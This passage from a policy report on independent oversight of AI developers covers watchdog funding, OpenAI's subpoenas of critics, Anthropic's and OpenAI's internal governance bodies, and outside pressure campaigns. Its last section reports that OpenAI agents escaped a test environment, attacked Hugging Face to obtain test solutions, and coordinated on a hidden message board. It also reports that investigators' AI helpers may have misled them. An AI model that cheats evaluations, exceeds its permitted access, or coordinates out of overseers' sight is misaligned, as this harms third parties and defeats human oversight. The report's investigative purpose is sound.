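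| Annual revenue | Levy at 0.01% | Evaluators | Levy at 0.1% | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 million | 4 | $20 million | 40 |
| $70 billion | $7 million | 14 | $70 million | 140 |

The lower rate would pay for only a small team, even when applied to the larger revenue. At the higher rate, one developer would contribute about as much in a year as METR raised from all its donors in six months. The levy would probably bring in money faster than evaluators could find qualified people, so the fund should be able to save what it doesn't spend.

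The base year matters almost as much as the rate. Here, a levy on the previous year's revenue would raise less than a third of what a levy on current revenue would. The work of checking a developer grows with its models and their use, so in a fast-growing industry a levy should be based on current revenue or on a budget that the state updates every year.

### Comparing the sources of money

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can live on the returns. An organisation that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $500 million to employ 40 evaluators at a total annual cost of $20 million. METR's $71 million would support only five. If Anthropic put the $1 billion it expects to invest over five years into an independent endowment, the endowment would provide $40 million a year, enough for 80 evaluators, and Anthropic could not take the money back after an unfavourable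 report. But spending the $1 billion over five years would provide $200 million a year, at a time when AI is changing quickly.

| Source | Independence | Stability | Fit to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Strong, if developers cannot negotiate the budget or choose who receives it | Good, but legislators can repeal it | Good; can pay for monitoring before anything goes wrong |
| Intervenor compensation | Fairly strong; the regulator judges each claim | Poor; money arrives late and only if the group contributes | Poor without a proceeding; useful for rulemaking and enforcement cases |
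| Endowment | Strong, once the donor gives up control | Very good, though investments can lose value | Good; can support years of work on unlikely dangers |
| Direct fees | Weak; the developer can hire someone else | Poor for the evaluator | Mixed; quick to arrange, but the developer decides what to pay for |

Intervenor compensation fits frontier AI least well because it depends on a public decision that a group can influence. A utility needs approval to raise its rates, but a developer in Illinois needs none for its safety framework, so a group that finds a gap in the framework can't claim compensation. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have earned nothing under the utilities test, even if it helped the Attorney General, because the state made no decision adopting the complaint.

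A legislature could adapt the method by repaying groups the cost of any complaint that leads the state to investigate or a developer to correct a violation. Groups would still need money for the many searches that find nothing, which are a necessary part of looking for rare dangers. Grants funded by a levy could cover those searches.

A levy is the best source for the regular work of evaluation, provided the law fixes the budget for several years and keeps developers out of decisions about grants. But the body that distributes the grants could itself be captured, or could stop funding a group that embarrassed the government. At least one group should therefore have enough money from donations or an endowment to criticise that body without risking its own survival. An endowed group would be hard to remove if it became lazy, since nobody could cut its income, so its founding rules should let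 an outside body replace its directors.

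## Legal and reputational pressure on watchdogs

A watchdog with secure funding can still lose much of it to legal bills. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its court case with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business.

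### What OpenAI asked for and why

Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the bid was a sham and that Musk was running a campaign of harassment against the company. A judge let the counterclaims proceed in August, so OpenAI could seek evidence about the alleged campaign from people outside the case, as long as its requests were relevant and did not impose an undue burden.

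The subpoenaed organizations included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Some people also received personal subpoenas, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's conduct here, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the nine requests that OpenAI sent to Calvin:

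| Subject | Number of requests | Limited to links with Musk or other named parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding or funding Encode | 2 | Yes |
| Contact or coordination over OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | 2 | Yes |
| Musk's role in an open letter to OpenAI | 1 | Yes |
| Bids to buy OpenAI | 1 | No, covers any bid |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | 1 | No |
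| OpenAI's governance and any change to it | 1 | No |
| SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | 1 | No |

The request about SB 53 caused the most anger. Encode was campaigning for the bill, and California's legislature was still debating it when a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home in August. Calvin says the request covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

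Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that Kwon wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request, that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that the deputy had called ahead. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, accused the groups of dodging questions about who funds them.

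Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputes that this was routine. Encode had filed its brief as an outside adviser to the court, and Page says the brief already disclosed who paid for it. He also says that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed nothing in the case. They shared an opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. Page is not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups on the campaign against it, but anyone can check the court record for the briefs.

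OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics, but it is much less clear why it needed every message about a state bill. The journalist Timothy Lee suggests that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them poorly. If so, the company's leaders did not set out to frighten the groups, though Kwon's later defence makes this explanation less convincing. No court has found that OpenAI intended to intimidate anyone.

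The court restricted OpenAI's search for evidence about Musk's bid. In August 2025, a magistrate judge wrote that he was reconsidering his earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". On 29 August, he postponed further discovery about the bid and any role Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025). Meta had called its own subpoena "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025). He did not decide whether the non-profits had to answer their subpoenas, and no ruling on their objections is publicly known. Kwon said in October that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

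OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. In 2026, a jury threw out Musk's lawsuit against the company, PBS reported. The jury was not judging the non-profits or the subpoenas.

### One small organisation's response

The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and an income of less than $75,000 in the year before the subpoena. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gives the fullest account of what happened to the group.

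On 19 August, a man brought legal documents to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project. They asked for the name of every funder and for all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Midas Project had published a long report on OpenAI that drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the names of these former employees, who had criticised the company.

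Johnston had three options:

- **Comply.** He would have had to search every relevant email and text message, and would have exposed his sources.
- **Object in writing.** Under the federal rules, a recipient can object within 14 days, or sooner if the deadline for producing the documents is earlier. The recipient need not produce the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order it.
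- **Ask a judge to quash the subpoena.** A judge must cancel or narrow one that imposes an undue burden, but the recipient has to pay for the motion.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with a subpoena and moving to quash it would both be expensive. If a lawyer spent 60 hours on a subpoena at $500 an hour, the bill would be $30,000, at least 40% of the Midas Project's income that year. Grimmelmann thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

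Johnston found a lawyer and compared notes with other recipients. He learned that he did not have to hand over all the documents, and he avoided doing so. Encode also objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers did talk and that the exchanges were civil. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimates saved the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

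When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached refused. He says at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. No insurer has publicly confirmed his account, and the refusals may reflect ordinary caution about a group that has just entered a legal dispute. But if he is right, a subpoena that costs OpenAI little can leave a watchdog uninsured against later lawsuits, even if the watchdog never hands over a document.

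Kwon also suggested that the Midas Project had formed suspiciously close to the time of Musk's lawsuit. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replies that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had criticised xAI more harshly than OpenAI. Musk first sued at about the time the group started, but the timing alone isn't evidence of a connection.

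### Lawsuits, account bans and political money

Companies under Musk's control have sued critics. In 2023, X, the social network that he later merged with xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of collecting data in breach of X's terms of service and sought tens of millions of dollars in damages for the loss of advertisers. In March 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the case and found that X was punishing the group for its speech. X appealed the decision.

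X had more success in Texas, where it sued Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media. Media Matters had published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manipulated the feed to produce pairings that hardly any real user would see. If so, X had a fair complaint about the method. A judge let the case proceed in 2024, although an appeals court paused an order requiring Media Matters to hand over information about its donors. The New York Times reported that Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees in this and related disputes by July 2025.

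A company can also win a lawsuit over a breach of its terms of service. A court ruled in 2022 that the data company hiQ had broken the user agreement of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, by copying profiles and using fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000. hiQ was a business, not a watchdog, but a researcher who collected data in the same way could face a similar claim.

Blocking a researcher's account costs a company less than suing. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a tool that collected data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said the tool also collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. It claimed that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act, but the commission's staff publicly denied that the settlement required this.

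AI developers have similar powers over people who test their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict attempts to bypass safeguards, but many safety tests involve such attempts. In 2024, OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access if they kept trying to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film scenes. Developers do need such rules, because a criminal seeking help with a weapon may send the same prompts as a researcher.

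Political spending puts pressure on watchdogs' allies. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, opposes state regulation of AI. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and *OpenAI #15* calls OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, its architect. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. This spending is lawful, but it gives legislators who expect to become targets a reason to avoid supporting a watchdog's proposals.

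### Legal defences and their limits

Many American states have anti-SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") statutes, which let courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence speech. In California, if the defendant shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes out the claim and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this law when X sued it. Media Matters could not rely on Texas's version, because the federal appeals court covering Texas had ruled that it does not apply in federal courts. A company can therefore improve its chances by choosing where to sue.

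These statutes would not have helped Johnston or Calvin, because an anti-SLAPP motion strikes out a legal claim and OpenAI had made none against either of them. They could instead rely on the First Amendment, which gives political groups some protection against revealing their members, donors and internal discussions. In 2010, a federal appeals court used it to protect internal messages of the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage. A group must first show that disclosure would discourage people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and hard to get elsewhere. This is a strong defence against a demand for every funder's name, but a group needs a lawyer to use it.

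Federal rules also let a judge make a company pay for imposing an undue burden, but a small group would have to risk more legal fees to ask for this. A better rule would require anyone who subpoenas a non-profit about its public advocacy, in a case where the non-profit is not a party, to pay its reasonable response costs in advance. This would still allow a narrow question about Musk's donations but make a demand for everything more expensive.

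In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour for research, under which AI developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, with independent review of who qualifies. Without the second promise, a company could still stop the research by closing an account. Some developers already protect people who look for conventional security flaws, and the US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting such research. But that policy does not prevent a company from suing, and tests for bias or dangerous advice may fall outside it. A safe harbour for testing would not have covered the Midas Project, which mostly read documents and interviewed people.

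An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs. An evaluator can ask a developer for one in its access agreement, but a campaigner has no such agreement and would need a donor to make the promise. The weaker party can also end up giving the indemnity. Lee says a publication once asked him, as a freelancer, to cover its legal bills if anyone sued over his article.

Watchdogs could pay into a shared legal defence fund. If 20 groups each contributed $5,000 a year, the fund would have $100,000, enough to answer three subpoenas at $30,000 each. Answering seven in one summer would cost $210,000, so the fund would need a reserve or an outside donor. One lawyer could, however, reuse much of the work when the requests are nearly identical. Since OpenAI was looking for signs of coordination among its critics, the fund should publish its donors and leave each member in charge of its own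 campaigns.

Groups that sue developers have less protection. The four non-profits suing AI companies in San Francisco are parties to their case, so the companies can reasonably ask for budgets and staff records to test the groups' claim that they had to divert resources.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear the consequences. The subpoenas and the judge's concern about the scope of OpenAI's discovery are on record, but the evidence of harm comes mostly from the recipients. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and Johnston described the insurers' refusals. Grimmelmann predicted that the requests would be "chilling", but he had not measured whether anyone spoke less.

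The best-known recipients of the subpoenas, however, kept criticising OpenAI publicly. In 2026, Encode and the Midas Project both accused the company of breaking its safety promises. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, also criticised the subpoenas publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". These examples don't show whether the subpoenas deterred other people, because the news would not cover a former employee who decided not to call Johnston or a student who never started a watchdog.

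A proper test would compare subpoenaed groups with similar groups that were not subpoenaed, before and after August 2025. Researchers could count critical reports, hours spent on legal work, and sources who withdrew. Suppose subpoenaed groups went from ten reports a year to eight, while the others went from ten to twelve. The estimated effect would be a loss of four reports a year per group, because the subpoenaed groups would probably have increased their output too. If the news also frightened the comparison groups, the true loss would be larger. The estimate would be rough, because there were only about seven recipients and OpenAI chose them all because of their activities. Insurance would be easier to study, because researchers could ask the same insurers to quote for non-profits that were identical except for a recent subpoena.

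## Trustees and safety committees inside developers

A watchdog inside a company doesn't need subpoenas or negotiated access to get information. Anthropic and OpenAI have each created one with legal powers that no outside evaluator has. Anthropic's can elect directors, and OpenAI's can stop a model's release. Whether such a body can do a third party's work depends on how far the people it watches can pick its members, control what it sees or abolish it.

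### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this status lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, is meant to fill that gap. It has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its special Class T stock lets it elect and remove some directors.

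Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Paul Christiano, the one technical AI safety researcher among them, left in 2024 for a US government post. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors "in consultation with" the company, as Anthropic puts it. This keeps shareholders out of the choice, but it also means no rival group can challenge a trustee who has become too friendly with management.

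Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026. Later that year, Anthropic announced that he had given up the seat to become its Chief Global Affairs Officer. California's AB 1405 will forbid auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. The same rule would make sense for trustees, although Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee.

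The Class T stock entitles the trustees to notice of actions that could significantly change the company, but does not let them veto those actions. Anthropic has also consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and sent them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release. In 2023 a spokesperson said that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade the board, or replace directors and hope that the new ones acted in time.

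The only publicly known uses of the Trust's power are board appointments. In late 2023 it could fill one of five seats. It elected the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It then appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority, according to Anthropic.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Just Security treats this as a failure of internal accountability. The trustees may have objected, but they did not stop the change. If they agreed with it, perhaps for good reasons, the Trust was no check on the company's most important safety decision that year.

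### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That sounds like a majority, but one of the four seats comes with a condition. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives this breakdown:

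- The Trust elects three directors on its own.
- Shareholders elect three. The seven co-founders control this vote through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the total.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

HeadTopics expects Anthropic's founders to control the company's nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires nominating committees to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder or group controls. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

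Suppose the board splits three to three over delaying a model, and the seventh director votes to release it. The Trust could not replace that director without the committee's consent, and the founders could not choose a replacement themselves because the Trust makes the nomination. The Trust therefore has a majority only when the seventh director agrees with it, and it has to nominate someone the founders will accept.

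The listing also matters for who can abolish the Trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required share rose over time on the expectation that the company's technology would become more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Dissolving the Trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outside investors therefore can't dissolve it alone, and any one co-founder can block its dissolution.

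This protects the Trust well against impatient investors, but much less against founders who agree with each other. If the vote includes the Class F share, its 50.1% is already a majority, and the other shareholders' votes make no difference. The employees' votes may count instead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a Class E stock for employees that carries votes only on "certain limited matters". Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether a model needed more safety tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also concludes that the two groups together can overrule the Trust.

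Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each co-founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Mowshowitz notes that employees' Class E votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This voting rule may favour staff who care about the mission, but they can still believe that their own model is safe enough.

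The Trust should gain influence as the founders leave and the Class F share disappears. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company eventually, though he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The founders will still make the most dangerous decisions if those come in the next few years.

Listing also gives outsiders a limited way to challenge a company in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion. Several non-profits could pool $2 million, but they would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Experts say the company has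 wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take him back, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The directors who had focused on safety then lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without staff. Anthropic's structure gives such an alliance between leaders and employees a formal vote.

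OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman sat on it at first but left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a release. The committee had already reviewed the safety tests for the o1 model, which OpenAI released.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, under pressure from a coalition of non-profits, made their approval depend on conditions. The main terms, from October 2025, are:

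- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the business's. He can attend the business's board meetings and receives its papers.
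- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the business's board.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's Attorney General advance notice of significant changes to how it governs the business.

On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's, because the committee can halt a release directly and two public officials have an interest in whether OpenAI keeps to the terms. But the committee is less separate from the company. It had four members at the time of the restructuring, and all except Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, were also directors of the business. The Foundation owned about 26% of the business, so it had more money to give away if OpenAI grew, whereas the Trust's Class T stock pays nothing.

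Outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Just Security points out that the committee did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The committee may have examined the features and found them acceptable, or it may never have considered them.

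The power to halt releases would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI. To prevent it, the committee would have had to use its wider power to demand safeguards before the test began.

Under OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators, the committee can now hear disputes and will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. If these show that an unreleased model is dangerous, the committee will have the evidence and the power to block its release, but the public will not know that the committee faced this decision. The agreement would be much stronger if the committee had to tell the two attorneys general about any serious warning it received and how it responded.

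### Meta's Oversight Board and a panel that Google closed

Meta's Oversight Board shows that an internal body can publish its decisions. It has 21 members and is funded by a trust that Meta set up with $130 million in 2019. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. In a recent case, according to Just Security, Meta removed an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities and restored it after the Board overruled the company. A committee of the Board tracks how Meta responds to the Board's non-binding recommendations and publishes an assessment.

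Meta loses little when its Oversight Board overrules it on content, because restoring a video costs almost nothing, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost a developer billions. The Board has far less control over expensive decisions. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, the Board could not block the decision, and three months later it criticised the company for acting hastily.

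DeepMind, the British AI company that Google owns, appointed unpaid reviewers in 2016 to scrutinise its health business. They could question staff, and they commissioned an outside security audit. In their yearly reports, they criticised the company in places and asked it to be clearer about its relationship with Google. In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the panel ended. The reviewers had done much of a third party's work for two years, but they had no say in whether their work continued.

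Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both made up of its own executives and researchers. Meta's safety framework leaves decisions about dangerous models to senior leaders, and Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, does not review those decisions. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, and its 2025 framework relies on "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. People in these roles may do careful work, but they report to the managers whose decisions they are checking.

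| Body | Who appoints and removes members | What it sees | What it can stop | Whom it answers to | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Notice of major changes; safety reports before release | Nothing directly; can replace three directors, and a fourth with consent | Its legal purpose; founders and shareholders can dissolve it | Appointments |
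| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Safety assessments; Transluce's full findings | The release of a model | The Foundation's board | Its decisions are private |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The Board recruits new members | The posts and policies under review | Meta's decision on a post | Its charter and the trust that funds it | Rulings, recommendations and Meta's responses |
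| DeepMind's health panel (2016–2018) | DeepMind | Staff and documents | Nothing | Nobody formally | Yearly reports |

### What internal bodies do better

Supporters of internal bodies argue that a developer will share more information with people who keep it confidential. The chair of OpenAI's committee receives the same documents as the directors of its business, while outside evaluators have to negotiate for access. An internal body can also act sooner. The OpenAI committee can halt a model before anyone uses it, whereas California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

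Another defence is that too much independence can damage a company. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings during a dispute over the brand, and a critic told Fortune that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. This helps explain why the Trust can choose directors but cannot dismiss staff.

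These advantages are good reasons to have internal bodies, but each depends on management. Five trustees can't read millions of agent logs, so unless they hire their own staff, they rely on summaries from company employees. A committee can act quickly only if someone tells it about a problem in time. Secrecy also removes the pressure to act. A committee that never publishes its decisions can't expose a bad bargain, and it can become part of one without outsiders noticing.

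An internal body is most useful when it receives an outside evaluator's findings, because it can order changes that the evaluator can only recommend. The evaluator needs to be able to tell at least a regulator that it has delivered a warning, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the body ignored the warning or never received it.

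## Episodes in which outsiders changed a developer's conduct

A company's own safety committee can order a change. Outsiders have to persuade the company or find someone who can force it. When a developer does change course after outside pressure, it may have had other reasons, so five questions help to judge how much credit the outsiders deserve:

1. What did the outsiders do?
2. Which power did they use, such as publicity, access or a complaint to an official?
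3. What did the company change, and when?
4. What else could explain the change?
5. Did the change last?

Pressure cannot have caused a change that came before it. Even when the change came afterward, the dates don't prove that the pressure worked, because the company may already have been planning the change.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the non-profit. The non-profit would hold shares and support charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

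In April 2025, opponents of the plan wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Fortune counted more than 30 experts among them, including nine former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) bases their legal argument on OpenAI's founding documents, which commit OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2025) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The signatories argued that building AGI was not itself the mission, so OpenAI had to show that giving up the non-profit's control would serve the public.

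The signatories could not stop the plan, but the attorneys general could, because they oversee charities. On 5 May, 18 days after the letter's date, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general.

The campaigners replied that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but lacked detail (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Their caution made sense, since "control" could mean running the business or only choosing its directors. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* went further and urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the non-profit a $100 billion stake. They instead let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions.

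Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the original proposal and the old structure:

| Feature | Before | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Over the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Over safety and security decisions, and over appointing directors |
| Control of AGI once it exists | Reserved for the non-profit | No | No |
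| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the new company's certificate of incorporation |
| Non-profit's share | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19%, with no right to profits above a cap | 26%, with no right to profits above a cap, but possibly more shares later |

The campaigners call this a substantial improvement on the proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They have an interest in claiming success, but they also list the points they lost. The rule that puts the mission first does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. The non-profit also receives extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed over caution.

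OpenAI had other reasons to keep the non-profit in charge of appointing directors. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special powers for the non-profit to fend off Elon Musk's takeover bid. This could explain why the non-profit kept some control, but not why OpenAI accepted conditions on safety. Pressure from the attorneys general better explains those conditions. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that OpenAI feared anything that would slow its fundraising, so the officials' power to block the plan was a serious threat.

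The campaign probably helped by giving the attorneys general legal arguments and showing that the public cared. It is impossible to say how much it helped, because the officials negotiated in private and might have demanded similar terms anyway. OpenAI's thanks to "civic leaders" are weak evidence of the campaign's influence, since the company had a reason to please them.

The concessions are likely to last longer than a voluntary promise. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and the officials can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review a transaction that would weaken the non-profit's rights. But the campaigners cannot enforce the terms themselves, and OpenAI subpoenaed some of them within months of the letter.

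### How METR and Redwood got into OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

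The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test.

METR then publicly called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The two organisations already had researchers inside OpenAI for their summer pilot, which probably made agreement easier. Neither could demand access, but OpenAI had just had a very public failure and needed someone credible to examine it.

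Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe terms that left OpenAI with a lot of control. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their public report. For example, it allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

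The investigators originally had two days on site. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They spent six days on site in total and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. This is a small but clear case of outsiders changing a developer's conduct, since their criticism led directly to OpenAI sharing more evidence.

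The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves in six days, because many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

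They also acknowledge another source of bias. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes a removal.

### What the investigation added

OpenAI had already revealed that its agents used a secret message board, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The investigators' report, published on 26 August, added several facts:

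- **Scale.** About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.
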